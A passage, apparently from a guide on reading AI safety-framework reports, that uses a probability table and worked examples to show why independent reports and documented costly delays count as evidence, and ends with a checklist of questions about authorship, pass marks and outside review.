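| One favourable self-report | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Three independent favourable reports | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| One documented costly delay | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| No documented costly delay | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |

Three favourable reports raise the chance to 59% only if they are independent. If the same person wrote all three, the second and third may add almost nothing, leaving the chance close to 53%. It would take 14 independent reports to change a reader's estimate as much as one documented delay.

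A delay is much weaker evidence that a framework matters if something else could have caused it. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, gave OpenAI another reason to slow its work on Astra. If 30 of the 100 companies with ineffective frameworks would have paused anyway after such an incident, the chance that the framework matters falls from 83% to about 63%.

Once the law requires every company to publish a safety report, publishing one no longer helps readers tell careful companies from the rest, so they have to rely on what the report contains.

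### Questions to ask

1. Who wrote the report, and did they design the framework or get help from somebody who did?
2. What would have happened if the result had been bad? If the answer is "nothing", it was a worked example.
3. Which versions of the framework and the AI system did the team use?
4. Where did each pass mark come from, and did the team choose it before seeing the results?
5. Which requirements did the team skip, replace or reinterpret?
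6. Does the report admit anything that its authors would have preferred to hide?
7. How many other teams started and gave up?
8. What would the same people have done with the time and money if the framework hadn't existed?
9. Who outside the organisation saw the full evidence, and could the organisation have stopped them from publishing their opinion?
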